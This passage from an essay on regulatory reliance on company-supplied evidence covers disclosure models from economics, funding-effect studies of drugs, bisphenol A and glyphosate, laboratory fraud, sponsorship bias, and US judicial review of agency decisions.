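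Suppose there is a 30% chance that the drug damages the liver. If it does, the company will admit this 30% of the time, and if it does not, the company will raise a false alarm 1% of the time. An admission then has a likelihood ratio of 30 and raises the probability of damage to 93%. A neutral laboratory that finds damage in 90% of harmful drugs, and wrongly in 10% of harmless ones, has a ratio of 9, so its warning raises the probability to only 79%. The company is far less likely than the laboratory to warn of real damage, but the regulator has more reason to believe its warning. A company report of no damage is weak evidence, since it raises the probability that the drug is harmless only from 70% to 77%.

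How often companies admit facts that count against them depends on what they stand to lose. The regulator also has to be sure that an admission really is against the company's interest. A manufacturer whose patent on an old weed killer is about to expire may be glad to publicise its dangers if it has a newly patented replacement to sell. A company may also admit that its product causes a mild rash to make its denial of liver damage seem more candid.

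### Judging the study on its merits

Many scientists object to giving the source of evidence so much attention. The Society of Toxicology declared in 2008 that research should be judged on its scientific merit, whoever paid for it and wherever it was done. On this view, a tumour is the same whether a company's pathologist or a professor counts it, and doubting a good study because of its sponsor looks like attacking the person instead of the argument.

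*Financial Conflicts of Interest and Criteria for Research Credibility* (Elliott, 2014) examines ten criteria that Conrad and Becker proposed in 2011 for assessing studies without regard to who funded them. They include peer review, public release of the data, prior registration and a guarantee that the lead scientist controls the design. Elliott finds that most of the criteria tend to go with quality but do not measure it, since a scientist can, for example, release all the data from a terrible study. The source of funding is also claimed only to correlate with quality.

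Only one criterion, whether the design suits the purpose, bears directly on a study's credibility, and Elliott thinks the proposed ways of applying it are weak. Compliance with good laboratory practice shows that the laboratory followed its reported design and recorded the data accurately, but not that the design was good. Peer reviewers also miss things. Elliott cites Richard Smith, a former editor of the *British Medical Journal*, who found it almost impossible for reviewers to keep up with the ways drug companies obtain favourable results. An agency could examine each study closely itself, but few have the staff to do that for hundreds of studies. Elliott concludes that such criteria are likely to be ineffective or impractical in many cases, and that regulators should also consider the source of funding.

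To the objection that considering a study's funding attacks the person, Elliott replies that scientists routinely correct for errors in their instruments and have no reason to exempt themselves. He concedes that nobody knows precisely how well funding predicts credibility, although company-funded studies favour their sponsors more often than others do, but he argues that the evidence for the other criteria is no better. That justifies adding funding to the criteria but doesn't establish how much weight a regulator should give it.

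The twenty runs suggest a stronger reply to the objectors. The one report that the company submits is flawless on its merits, and reading it more carefully would not reveal the nineteen others, but a regulator who knows the source can infer what might be missing. The objectors are right that a regulator who knew everything about how a company designed, ran and selected its tests would learn nothing more from the company's name. The more a regulator learns about how the evidence was produced, the less it needs to ask who paid for it, which is why Conrad and Becker's own criterion of prior registration helps.

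Elliott sees the greatest risk where results are open to interpretation and somebody has both a strong incentive and the opportunity to distort them. He does not want regulators to suspect everything that industry pays for. A shoe company that misjudges comfort will soon hear from its customers, so it has good reason to get that research right. Its incentive is different when it studies whether a glue in the sole causes a slow disease that nobody will trace back to the shoe. Public bodies can face similar temptations, as when the US Department of Energy pays for research on whether its own facilities dispose of nuclear waste safely. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025), a survey experiment on the credibility of economics research, counts professional and ideological stakes as conflicts, as well as financial ones.

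Removing any one of Elliott's three conditions reduces the risk. A public body can remove the opportunity by choosing the design and the laboratory while the company pays, much as the citizens behind the glyphosate initiative wanted. Legislators can sometimes make the decision depend less on disputed science. A 1989 Massachusetts law requires firms that use large amounts of certain suspect chemicals to explain why they need them and whether they have alternatives, so the state does not first have to win an argument about rat studies. Discounting every company study by a fixed amount would work less well, because it would penalise a company that ran its test once and published the log, while a less scrupulous rival could offset the discount by running the test twenty more times and submitting another pass.

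## When a company has reason to disclose bad news

A regulator can also learn from what a company leaves out. If a maker of child car seats publishes crash results for every speed up to 50 km/h and none above it, a parent may suspect that the seat does badly at 60 km/h. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that such suspicion can force a seller to reveal everything it knows, even if it has no competitors. Paul Milgrom published a game-theoretic version of the argument in the same year.

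The result depends on strong assumptions, several of which often fail in real regulation. Much depends on who loses when the company says nothing.

### Why a silent company gives itself away

Grossman's example is a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may keep quiet, but may not lie. A buyer should assume an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more.

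Suppose a flame retardant has a safety grade from 1 (worst) to 5, and all five grades are equally common. The company knows the grade from its tests. It can withhold the results but cannot forge them. The regulator knows that the company has the results and can check them at no cost if they are disclosed. It grants a licence whose length in years equals the grade it expects, so the company always gains if its product looks safer.

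A trusting regulator would treat a silent company as average and give it a three-year licence. Companies with grades 4 and 5 can do better by showing their results, so they do. Once the regulator notices this, it knows that the silent companies have grades 1 to 3, and it gives them only two years. Now a company with grade 3 does better by disclosing, and once those companies disclose, so does a company with grade 2.

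| Grades the regulator thinks silent companies have | Licence for a silent company | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 years | Grades 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 years | Grade 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 years | Grade 2 |
| 1 | 1 year | Nobody |

A company with grade 1 gains nothing by disclosing, but the regulator can now infer its grade from its silence. A regulator that assumes from the start that a silent company has grade 1 reaches the same result in one step, because every company above grade 1 then discloses to get more than a single year. Vague statements don't help a company either. The regulator will read "at least grade 3" as exactly grade 3, since a company with grade 4 would have said "at least grade 4".

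Under these assumptions, a duty to disclose adds nothing to a ban on lying. The regulator learns the truth without running its own tests, even if the company would rather not reveal it.

### When a second source helps

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985; journal version 1986) qualifies the common expectation that the truth will come out when interested parties compete to persuade, as they do in court. A decision maker who reasons like the sceptical regulator, and who knows which facts matter and what the company wants, may need no competing source. Competition does not generally make up for a decision maker's lack of sophistication or information.

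In the flame retardant example, a naive regulator gives every silent company three years, so companies with grades 1 and 2 stay silent and benefit. A second manufacturer of the same chemical doesn't change this, because it also wants a long licence. A poorly informed regulator has a different problem, because staff who don't know that flame retardants can affect the thyroid will not notice that the file contains no thyroid study.

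Competition does help when the parties' interests are opposed enough that one of them gains by correcting any mistake the regulator makes. Suppose a rival sells an alternative to the flame retardant, has the same test results and wants the licence to be as short as possible. The rival will reveal a grade of 1 or 2, and the manufacturer will reveal a 4 or 5. If the grade is 3, neither has a reason to reveal it, but the naive regulator's guess of three years is then correct.

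Regulators can't count on finding an opposed party that has evidence and is willing to disclose it. The neighbours of a sprayed field have the opposite interest to the manufacturer's but no test results, while a competitor with a chemically similar product may have results but prefer not to disclose them. Opposed parties can also help monitor officials. Palumbo, in *Decision Rules and Optimal Delegation of Information Acquisition*, argues that when a decision maker has wide discretion, the parties directly involved should gather the information, because their conflicting interests are a check on abusive decisions. The drawback, on Palumbo's account, is that they manipulate the information.

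### When the regulator does not know what the company knows

The argument fails if a silent company might have no results to disclose, because a company with bad news can then pass for one with no news. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye analysed this case in 1985.

Suppose that only half of 100 flame retardant companies have tested their product, and the regulator cannot tell which. The 50 untested products have an average grade of 3, and the 50 tested ones include ten at each of the five grades. If the tested companies with grades 1 and 2 keep quiet, the 70 silent companies have an average grade of about 2.6. The regulator cannot tell them apart, so it gives each a licence of about 2.6 years. Tested companies with grades 1 and 2 are better off silent, and those with grade 3 or above are better off disclosing, so no company has a reason to change.

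Twenty companies have hidden bad results from the regulator even though it reasoned perfectly. The untested companies also suffer, because they get less than the three years their products deserve on average. If only one company in ten lacked results, a silent company would get about 1.7 years, and only companies with grade 1 would hide their results. A regulator can therefore make its scepticism more effective by finding out which tests companies have run, for example from a public register of studies.

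### When the company can stretch the evidence

Outright forgery and perfect proof are extremes, and a company can often do something in between by presenting moderately good evidence in the same form as excellent evidence. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) examines what happens when the party disclosing evidence has limited room to misreport it and also chooses in private what to find out.

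Escudé's numerical example can be applied to an imagined medical implant. Everyone initially thinks there is a 25% chance that it is safe. The company earns nothing if the regulator puts the chance below 40%, €1 million from a restricted licence if the regulator puts it between 40% and 80%, and €3 million from a full licence at 80% or more. Testing is free. The company can obtain a certificate if the chance of safety after testing is 50% or higher, but the certificate does not show the exact figure.

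If the regulator could watch the testing, the company would design tests that either prove the implant unsafe or raise the chance that it is safe to 80%. Because that chance starts at 25%, the good result can come up only 31% of the time, and the company would earn €0.94 million on average. But because the regulator can't watch, the company could secretly make the tests a little easier and get the certificate more often, with evidence that justified only a 70% chance of safety. The regulator foresees this and treats every certificate as evidence of a 50% chance. The company then has no reason to aim any higher. It gets a certificate and a restricted licence half the time, and earns €0.5 million on average.

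The regulator believes what the company believes, so it is not deceived. But the company has learned less than it would have under observation, because it looks only for what it can credibly report. Regulators who worry only about false claims will overlook this lost information. The company would also benefit from tighter certification. In Escudé's example, adding a certificate for a 90% chance of safety raises its average earnings to €0.83 million.

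In Escudé's model, the regulator does best when only conclusive proof of safety is credible and the company can say anything it likes about weaker evidence, because the company then tests until it knows the answer and reports it. This would be poor advice for pesticides. Escudé assumes that research is free and can deliver certainty, but no toxicologist can prove that a chemical never causes cancer. A company that could not meet the standard would probably not test at all.

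Falsification also weakens the case for listening to opposed parties. *Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari 2021) studies two fully informed parties with conflicting interests who can lie but lose more the bigger the lie. Under plausible restrictions on what the decision maker believes, each party sometimes tells the truth and otherwise exaggerates. A decision maker who hears two conflicting reports knows that the truth lies somewhere between them, but not where, and can choose wrongly. An agency that hears a manufacturer and a campaign group disagree needs raw data and inspections, which make lying riskier, because the midpoint between their claims may be wrong.

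When a fact is too expensive to prove, Grossman suggests that the seller offer a warranty instead. A carmaker cannot easily show buyers how well it built an engine, but it can promise to pay for any breakdown, and buyers can take a refusal as a sign that the engine is poor. The promise is useful only if both sides can tell when the car has broken down. It is much harder to write a warranty for a cancer that appears after twenty years and has several possible causes.

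### When the company decides when to stop

Even complete and accurate evidence can serve the company's purposes if the company chooses when to stop collecting it. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models drug regulation with a company that pays for research and profits from approval whether or not the drug is good. Everyone sees the results as they arrive.

Suppose that approving a safe drug gives patients a benefit of 1 and approving a harmful one does them a harm of 3. A regulator acting for patients should then approve a drug if it is at least 75% likely to be safe, because at 75% the expected benefit and harm are equal. Suppose also that 50 of 100 new drugs are safe. If a company may apply only once and the regulator must answer yes or no, the company will stop its research as soon as the evidence puts the chance of safety at 75%. If the evidence never reaches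 that level and research costs nothing, the company will continue until it is certain that the drug is harmful.

All 50 safe drugs reach the threshold in this way, and so do about 17 harmful ones. Patients gain 50 from the safe drugs and lose 50 from the harmful ones, so they are no better off than if the regulator had refused all 100. Nobody has lied or hidden a result. Raz holds that an authority earns its position by being useful, and on that view this regulator has not earned its position.

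Henry and Ottaviani compare this arrangement with two that give the regulator more power, and match each of the three to a stage in the history of American drug law. Early in the twentieth century, companies could sell a drug when they liked and leave doctors and patients to decide whether to use it, although a 1906 law penalised misbranding. After a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed about 106 people, Congress in 1938 required companies to submit safety data before selling a drug, and the FDA gradually gained the power to ask for more data. After thalidomide caused birth defects, amendments in 1962 led to a system in which the agency can set its standard of proof before the research begins.

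A regulator that can ask for more evidence will hold out for more than 75%, because it does not pay for the research. Companies respond by abandoning doubtful drugs sooner, including some that would have turned out to be good. Both sides therefore do better if the regulator commits in advance to a standard somewhat more lenient than the one it would insist on case by case. If research were free and delay did not matter, the regulator could get every decision right.

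When research is expensive or delay is harmful, Henry and Ottaviani find that society is often better off leaving the company in control. Companies give up too early under every arrangement, but least often under this one. A regulator that ignores the company's benefit from approval can also set its standard too high. However, Henry and Ottaviani count the company's gains as well as patients' when they measure what is good for society. In their model, patients alone do at least as well when the regulator can ask for more evidence, and better still when it can set the standard beforehand. The argument for company control will therefore not persuade someone who thinks a medicines agency should serve patients.

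The company could see the results privately as they arrive and disclose them later with the same outcome, but only if the regulator knows how long the research lasted. As with the twenty runs of a test, the regulator has to know how much testing was done to get a result.

### Who loses from silence

In all these cases the company has a reason to do some research, because it needs to persuade somebody. It may have no such reason if it is allowed to sell its product until the authority justifies a restriction.

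Suppose a solvent will earn its maker €10 million if it can be sold. A safety test costs €1 million, and the maker thinks there is a 70% chance of passing. If the law requires approval before sale, the maker earns nothing without testing and an average of €6 million with it, after paying for the test. If the maker can sell the solvent without approval but a bad result would lead to a ban, testing still brings in €6 million on average, but not testing brings in the full €10 million. Testing therefore leaves the maker €6 million better off on average when approval is required and €4 million worse off when it isn't.

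A duty to report bad results can make matters worse by discouraging testing. Without it, the maker could test the solvent, hide a failure and still earn €9 million, so testing would cost it only €1 million. The duty raises that cost to €4 million. In *Commons Ignorance*, Wagner (2004) makes this criticism of American laws that require makers of pesticides and toxic substances to report adverse findings but do not require them to look for any. Disclosure duties for frontier AI developers could have the same weakness if they cover only what a developer already knows.

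Grossman's sceptical buyers could in principle punish a silent company even in a free market. Wagner, drawing on the legal scholar Mary Lyndon, explains why they seldom do so for toxic products. Buyers cannot easily verify or compare claims about long-term safety, so a manufacturer that pays for research gains few sales from it. The research can also do the manufacturer lasting damage if the result is bad, and a good result shows only that the product did not cause particular harms in a particular setting. The people who breathe a factory's fumes are also often not its customers.

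The history of tampons shows how much a company can leave undiscovered. In 1980 the US Center for Disease Control linked toxic shock syndrome, a sometimes fatal illness, to tampon use. It asked manufacturers for their safety research and received almost nothing. Johnson & Johnson had received 150 complaints of the more serious kind in the previous five years, but a California court later found that the company had never studied whether tampons were related to vaginal infection. In its second study, the agency identified the bacterium responsible within three to four weeks.

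American law has put the burden of producing evidence on the company for some chemicals and on the regulator for others. When Wagner wrote, makers of new pesticides had to test them before sale. But to require tests of an industrial chemical already on sale, the EPA generally needed evidence that it might be dangerous, which was hard to get without tests. Most notices that companies filed for new industrial chemicals contained little or no toxicity data. Congress strengthened the EPA's powers in 2016, so this describes the older law. In a 1997 case under another statute, a federal appeals court overturned the EPA's decision to put a chemical called DMP on a list of substances subject to disclosure rules. The only two studies available were poorly documented Soviet ones from the 1960s, and this lack of research helped keep DMP off the list.

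Even under an approval regime, the burden of proof can shift away from the company once its product is on the market. Wagner describes a study that found that male frogs exposed to low levels of the weed killer atrazine developed female reproductive organs. The manufacturer argued that the EPA should exclude the research until the agency had adopted an official test protocol for such effects, which Wagner thought might take decades. A company that needed a hundred studies to win approval may later benefit from doubt about its product's safety. Approvals that expire would put the burden back on the company, if officials are willing to let them lapse.

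Legislators can also penalize ignorance without requiring approval, and criminal law offers a precedent. *Criminally Ignorant* (2019) explains that if ignorance always excused a defendant, people would have an incentive to commit crimes without learning the incriminating facts, and that courts counter this with the doctrine of wilful ignorance. Wagner's *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022) proposes liability rules that would require companies to investigate harms they have deliberately avoided learning about.

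*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* argues that policies forcing companies to produce information often yield too much information of the wrong kind. Wagner (2011), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, warns that American administrative law gives participants an incentive to overwhelm agencies with material. A company that would lose too much by staying silent may instead bury a bad result in a very long submission. An approval authority can refuse to decide until the applicant produces a file its staff can read, but an agency that needs the information to justify a rule is less able to insist on this.

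### The same file under two defaults

The following is an inference from these economic models, which are not about legitimacy. Two countries could leave the same solvent on sale after their officials read the same three studies, which found no harm to the liver, lungs or skin.

In the first country, the law prohibited sale until the company had answered the regulator's questions about those three organs. An official can therefore tell a worried neighbour that the agency chose the questions and that the company could not sell until it had answered them all. This gives the neighbour a reason to trust the decision without relying on the company's goodwill.

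In the second country, the company could sell the solvent from the start and volunteered the studies when officials began to consider a limit. It might have skipped a study of nerve damage because it feared the result, and it would have faced no penalty for doing so. Officials can truthfully say that no study shows harm, but the company decided which studies to run. If makers of harmful solvents stay silent about nerve damage 95 times in 100 and makers of harmless ones always do, silence is only weak evidence of safety, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.05. The three studies helped to justify the first country's decision, but they may make the second country's decision look better founded than it is.

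The approval default doesn't guarantee a trustworthy file, since the company still has a motive to report selectively. It also keeps out some harmless products. The first country can't tell a small firm that has a harmless solvent but can't afford tests from a firm with something to hide, so it turns both away.

A legislature may reasonably decide that testing thousands of low-risk products would cost too much, and let companies sell them untested. That is a public choice to accept some ignorance, and voters can hold the legislature to account for it. Officials who apply such a law should tell the neighbour that it didn't require anyone to look for nerve damage, and should not present the lack of evidence as a finding that the solvent is safe.

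## What company-funded studies have found, compared with others

Since the mid-1990s, researchers have published hundreds of comparisons between company-funded medical studies and others. They look for a funding effect, the tendency of studies to favour whoever paid for them. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, they usually collect trials of a type of drug or device, sort them by declared funding, and compare how often each group favours the product.

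*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), pooled 75 studies that together compared more than 8,000 trials. Company-sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to find that the treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. If 50 in 100 other trials found that a treatment worked, about 64 in 100 company-sponsored trials would. An earlier version of the review, summarised in *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, also found that company-sponsored trials were less likely to report harms. By 2017 the reviewers thought the evidence was too weak to say whether they were.

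Companies do not always get the result they pay for, according to these figures. The figures also don't show how much of the difference the sponsors caused, because companies and public bodies often test different treatments.

### The same antidepressant trials in two archives

A 2008 study of antidepressants avoids that problem by comparing two records of the same trials. The psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues took 74 trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 patients, from the FDA's files and searched for each one in the medical journals.

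*Effectiveness of antidepressants* reports that the FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, meaning that the drug had clearly beaten a placebo. Journals published all but one of these. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that suggested success, and only three were published as failures. A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently successful, while the FDA's reviewers saw a success rate of 51%.

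The drugs also looked more effective in the journals than in the FDA's files. Their average advantage over placebo, commonly measured as a fraction of the usual spread in patients' scores, was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the files. The difference varied widely between drugs. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that using the FDA's data instead of the published data lowered the estimate by 10% for fluoxetine (Prozac) and by 41% for nefazodone.

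Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the exercise with 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 positive, and journals had published them all. Of the other 15, journals had published seven as failures and had not published six. The last two, both of desvenlafaxine, appeared only in a joint article that reported a success. Its authors had not used the trials' primary method of allowing for patients who dropped out. When Turner and colleagues combined the results from that method, they found no significant benefit.

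Even so, reporting had improved. The later paper, whose count differs slightly from the original, found that journals had openly reported 11% of the older drugs' unsuccessful trials and 47% of the newer drugs' unsuccessful trials. The inflation of the drugs' advantage fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and disappeared when the researchers counted only doses the FDA had unambiguously approved. They think new rules on registering trials and posting results were a major reason for the improvement, although lawsuits and bad publicity may have helped.

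Companies sponsored the trials in both archives, so the FDA's advantage over journal readers came from having the complete record, not from who ran the trials. Drug makers send the agency their protocols before trials begin, and must report every mid-stage and late-stage trial to get a drug approved. A company therefore can't hide a failed trial from the FDA or quietly change what the trial was meant to measure. Journal readers would probably have gotten a more accurate picture from seeing the 22 missing trials than from having a university repeat one of the published ones.

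Even with a complete record, regulators still have to use judgment. The FDA approved the antidepressant vilazodone in 2011 after two successful trials and five unsuccessful ones. A drug with a real but small effect will often fail to beat placebo in a trial of a few hundred people, so the five failures don't prove that vilazodone is useless. But they do make it look weaker. Its effect size relative to placebo was 0.16 in the FDA's files and 0.28 in the journals, which published none of the five. The FDA's published review included them, but few doctors look there.

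### Bisphenol A and glyphosate

Results differ much more by funder in safety studies of chemicals. Bisphenol A is used in hard plastics and the linings of food cans and can act like the hormone oestrogen. Vom Saal and Hughes (2005), in *An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A*, found 115 published animal studies of its effects at low doses. A significant effect was reported in 94 of the 104 government-funded studies and in none of the 11 industry-funded studies.

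Vom Saal and Hughes blame the design of the industry studies for part of the gap. Some used a strain of rat that, they argue, barely responds to oestrogens. But leaving out every study that used this rat makes the contrast sharper, with effects in 94 of 98 government-funded studies and none of eight industry-funded ones. The rat can therefore account for at most three of industry's 11 negative results. Two industry studies also had a positive control, a group of animals that received a chemical known to act like oestrogen. These animals showed no effect either, which suggests that the tests could not have detected one. The published articles did not identify these groups as positive controls.

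Hengstler, Foth and colleagues (2011) offered a different explanation in *Critical evaluation of key evidence on the human health hazards*, written on behalf of the German Society of Toxicology. Two of the nine authors worked for drug companies. University studies are usually exploratory, so they use few animals, measure many outcomes, and often count a difference as an effect if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. By that standard, a study that measured 45 unrelated outcomes of a harmless chemical would have a 90% chance of at least one false alarm. Journals also prefer to publish effects. Industry studies usually follow official guidelines, use more animals, and specify in advance which outcomes they will measure.

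If this is right, the government-funded studies have also been selected, because scientists and journals favour findings of an effect. Each side can also discount the other's best evidence. Hengstler and colleagues point out that a much-discussed finding of enlarged prostates in mice came from groups of seven animals, and that larger studies did not reproduce it, but those larger studies were the two in which the positive control had shown no effect.

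The committee defended the European safety limit of the time. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority set a limit 250,000 times lower. The argument over which studies should count has continued. In *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*, Leist, Buettner and colleagues (2024) call for criteria for choosing studies.

Studies of glyphosate show a similar gap. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified the weed killer as probably carcinogenic to humans. A year later the EPA concluded that it was not likely to be. Benbrook (2019), in *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions*, compared the laboratory tests for genetic damage that the two bodies cited. Since 2016, Benbrook has been an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate. The counts below come from his data.

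| Type of test | Company tests that found damage | Published tests that found damage |
|---|---|---|
| Mutations in bacteria | 0 of 51 | 1 of 7 |
| Chromosome damage (micronuclei) in live mammals | 1 of 29 | 10 of 20 |
| Direct damage to DNA | 0 of 2 | 59 of 68 |
| Other types | 0 of 13 | 19 of 27 |
| All types | 1 of 95 | 89 of 122 |

More than half of the company tests were for mutations in bacteria, which hardly anyone who tests glyphosate finds. The EPA requires only one such test of an active ingredient, and Benbrook observes that these tests are among the cheapest ways to add another negative result to the file. Outside scientists mostly looked for direct damage to DNA.

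If each type of test had found damage as often for the companies as it did in the published literature, the companies' mix of tests would have produced about 33 positive results out of 95, or 34%. The actual rates were 73% in the published studies and 1% in the companies' reports. The mix of tests therefore seems to explain roughly half of the gap, although some of the rates rest on only a handful of tests. Interpretation may explain part of the rest. Benbrook says that researchers on company studies sometimes see a response but class the test as negative, for instance because the dose was excessive.

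The two bodies also asked different questions. The EPA concentrated on pure glyphosate and the amounts people normally eat, while IARC gave weight to the mixtures farmers spray and to people with heavy exposure. Benbrook thinks IARC would probably not have called glyphosate a probable carcinogen if it had limited itself as the EPA did, so funding explains only part of their disagreement.

The EPA considers its evaluation of glyphosate "more robust" than IARC's because IARC looks only at published data, and Bayer, which sells glyphosate, often quotes the passage. The antidepressant trials show why unpublished studies can be valuable. But the FDA knew which trials existed, whereas Benbrook points out that nobody knows how many glyphosate tests the companies ran and never submitted. Company studies have also differed from published ones on the weed killer atrazine. *Credibility of Scientists*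 (Sass, 2006), a letter from an environmental group, cites a paper by EPA scientists and others in which the mutation studies submitted by companies were all negative, unlike those in the published literature.

### Industrial Bio-Test and good laboratory practice

All these comparisons take it for granted that somebody actually did the tests. In the 1970s that was not always so. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, in Illinois, was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. It had conducted about 22,000 toxicology studies, according to Rosner and Markowitz (2023), in *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It*, and did more than a third of all the tests in the country's private laboratories. (Both historians have testified against Monsanto, its largest customer.)

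An assistant toxicologist described wild rats getting into the rooms and chewing the feet of the caged animals. Some dead rats decomposed so badly that nobody could examine their tissues, and staff replaced others with live ones without recording it. He said that when body weights were missing, his superior, Paul Wright, made up numbers. Wright had come from Monsanto and later went back there.

The FDA noticed inconsistent data in one of the laboratory's studies in 1976 and began to look at others. In 1983 a federal court convicted Wright and two of his former colleagues of fraud. By then American regulators, including the FDA in 1978, had introduced rules for good laboratory practice. Under these rules, one scientist takes responsibility for each study and follows a written protocol. A quality unit that has no part in the study inspects the work. The laboratory must keep the raw data and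 specimens so that an inspector can compare them with the final report.

Someone who invents body weights now has to forge the underlying records as well, and get them past colleagues and inspectors. The rules do much less to prevent other things that Monsanto did. When tests of its PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, were less favourable than it had hoped, the company had the laboratory repeat some of them "to arrive at better conclusions". A 1975 draft report described one PCB as "slightly tumorigenic", and the laboratory changed this to "does not appear to be carcinogenic" at Monsanto's request. Today the tumour counts should survive in the archive, and an official who asked for them could dispute the wording. But a company is still allowed to repeat a disappointing study. Each laboratory has to keep a list of its studies, which would help an inspector find the first attempt if the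 company used the same laboratory for both.

Elliott also noted that following Good Laboratory Practice rules does not show that a study was well designed. Myers and colleagues (2009), in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, complained that the FDA had declared bisphenol A safe mainly on the basis of a few industry-funded studies that followed these rules. Tyl (2009), lead author on studies they had criticised, replied in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* that such studies also follow official test guidelines. Those guidelines do govern design, for example by setting a minimum number of animals, but a regulator still has to ask whether they cover the harm in question.

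### Why well-run studies can still favour the sponsor

Lundh and colleagues found that company-funded trials did no worse than others on most standard quality checks, such as whether patients were assigned to the drug at random and whether researchers kept track of them. The company-funded trials did better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who is getting the drug. These results suggest that sloppy work doesn't explain the funding effect.

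One innocent explanation is that companies test more promising products. Suppose a company drops its weakest drugs early, so that 64 of every 100 it takes into large trials work, while universities test riskier ideas and only 50 in 100 work. Honest trials would then produce about the same ratio as the Cochrane review found. A regulator who discounted every company trial would be penalising the company for choosing its drugs well.

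This may explain some of the difference in drug trials, but it can't explain the other comparisons. The bisphenol A studies all tested the same chemical, and the antidepressant trials in the journals came from the FDA's own list. Quality checks also miss much of what a sponsor can influence. A trial can be randomized, blinded and complete but still compare a new painkiller with too low a dose of the old one. Lundh and colleagues also found that conclusions agreed with results less often in company-sponsored papers than in others.

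Sponsors can bias a whole field without influencing any individual scientist, as the philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner show in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017). Scientists use different methods, and a company can fund those whose methods already give results it likes. The money helps these scientists publish more, and universities hire and promote people who publish.

Suppose 100 laboratories test chemicals. Half use a method that detects 80% of harmful ones, and half use a method that detects 20%. A manufacturer funds only the laboratories with the weaker method, so each funded laboratory trains three successors while each unfunded one trains one, and the successors keep their teachers' methods. After two generations, 90% of laboratories use the weaker method, and the average laboratory detects 26% of harmful chemicals instead of 50%, even though no one has changed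 a method or distorted a result.

Holman and Bruner's historical example is a group of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Companies supported researchers who judged the drugs by whether they suppressed the irregular beats, and the drugs did suppress them. A large publicly funded trial later found that patients who took either of two of these drugs died more than twice as often as patients who took a placebo.

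Disclosing conflicts of interest would not have prevented this, because the scientists believed in their methods and would have used them anyway. Holman and Bruner warn that independent funding could make the problem worse, because a public body that rewards scientists for having many publications may end up supporting those whom company money made productive. Even the independent evidence a regulator uses can therefore come from a method that the industry made popular.

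### What exactly is wrong with a biased study

Reutlinger (2020), in *What is epistemically wrong with research affected by sponsorship bias?*, argues that the researchers make a false claim about how strongly their data support their conclusion. Such a study can mislead without any dishonesty, because the data may be accurate and the researchers may believe what they say.

If a strain of rat barely responds to oestrogens, its members would probably stay healthy whether or not bisphenol A harms people. Their good health therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and a scientist who presents it as evidence of safety for humans is mistaken about what it supports. Reutlinger applies the same analysis to a year-long study of the arthritis drug Celebrex, sponsored by the drug's maker. The published article reported fewer side effects than with older drugs, but it used only the first six months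 of data, and the advantage disappeared over the whole study. The six-month data alone did support the claim, but Reutlinger holds that researchers should judge a claim by all the data from their study.

The philosopher Torsten Wilholt had earlier argued that the fault lies in breaking the research community's accepted standards, such as a convention against using insensitive rats. Reutlinger objects that a convention can itself be unjustified. Holman and Bruner's model makes this objection more pressing, because company money could turn the weaker method into the accepted standard. Scientists who used it would then be doing nothing wrong on Wilholt's view, but on Reutlinger's they would still be overstating their evidence.

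The philosopher Daniel Steel has examined a harder case for Reutlinger, in which a claim is misleading but arguably true. An article on the antidepressant paroxetine called it "generally well tolerated" in adolescents, although 11 of the 93 who took it had serious adverse effects, compared with two in the placebo group. Most patients did tolerate the drug, so the statement is true on one reading. Reutlinger replies that readers of a medical article would naturally take it to mean that serious harm was rare and hardly more common than with placebo, which the data contradict.

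Selective reporting raises a problem that this reply does not solve. In the earlier example, a company submitted seven of its ten rat studies. Each of the seven reports may describe its own data accurately, and the company makes a false claim only when it presents them as the evidence on its product. The regulator can ask the company to state in the dossier that these are all the studies it ran. Leaving out three would then make that statement false, and an inspector could check it against laboratory records.

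## United States law on agencies that adopt a company's work

Someone harmed by an American agency's decision can usually ask a federal court to set it aside. The judges review the agency's reasoning, using tests from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, and don't decide for themselves whether the product is safe. Neither of the two main tests requires independent evidence.

### Two tests of the agency's reasoning

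Courts apply the substantial-evidence test to decisions that follow a formal hearing and to others for which Congress has required it. They apply the arbitrary-or-capricious test to most other decisions, including ordinary rules and approvals.

Evidence is substantial if a reasonable person could accept it as enough to support the conclusion. Some courts used to stop reading once they found such evidence on the agency's side. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Universal Camera* (1951), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Judicial Review of Administrative Action*. The National Labor Relations Board had ordered a company to take back an employee dismissed for testifying. The Court held that judges must consider the whole record, including whatever "fairly detracts from" the weight of the agency's evidence. In this case, that included the contrary findings of the Board's own hearing examiner.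 But where the evidence fairly supports two views, judges may not replace the agency's choice with their own.

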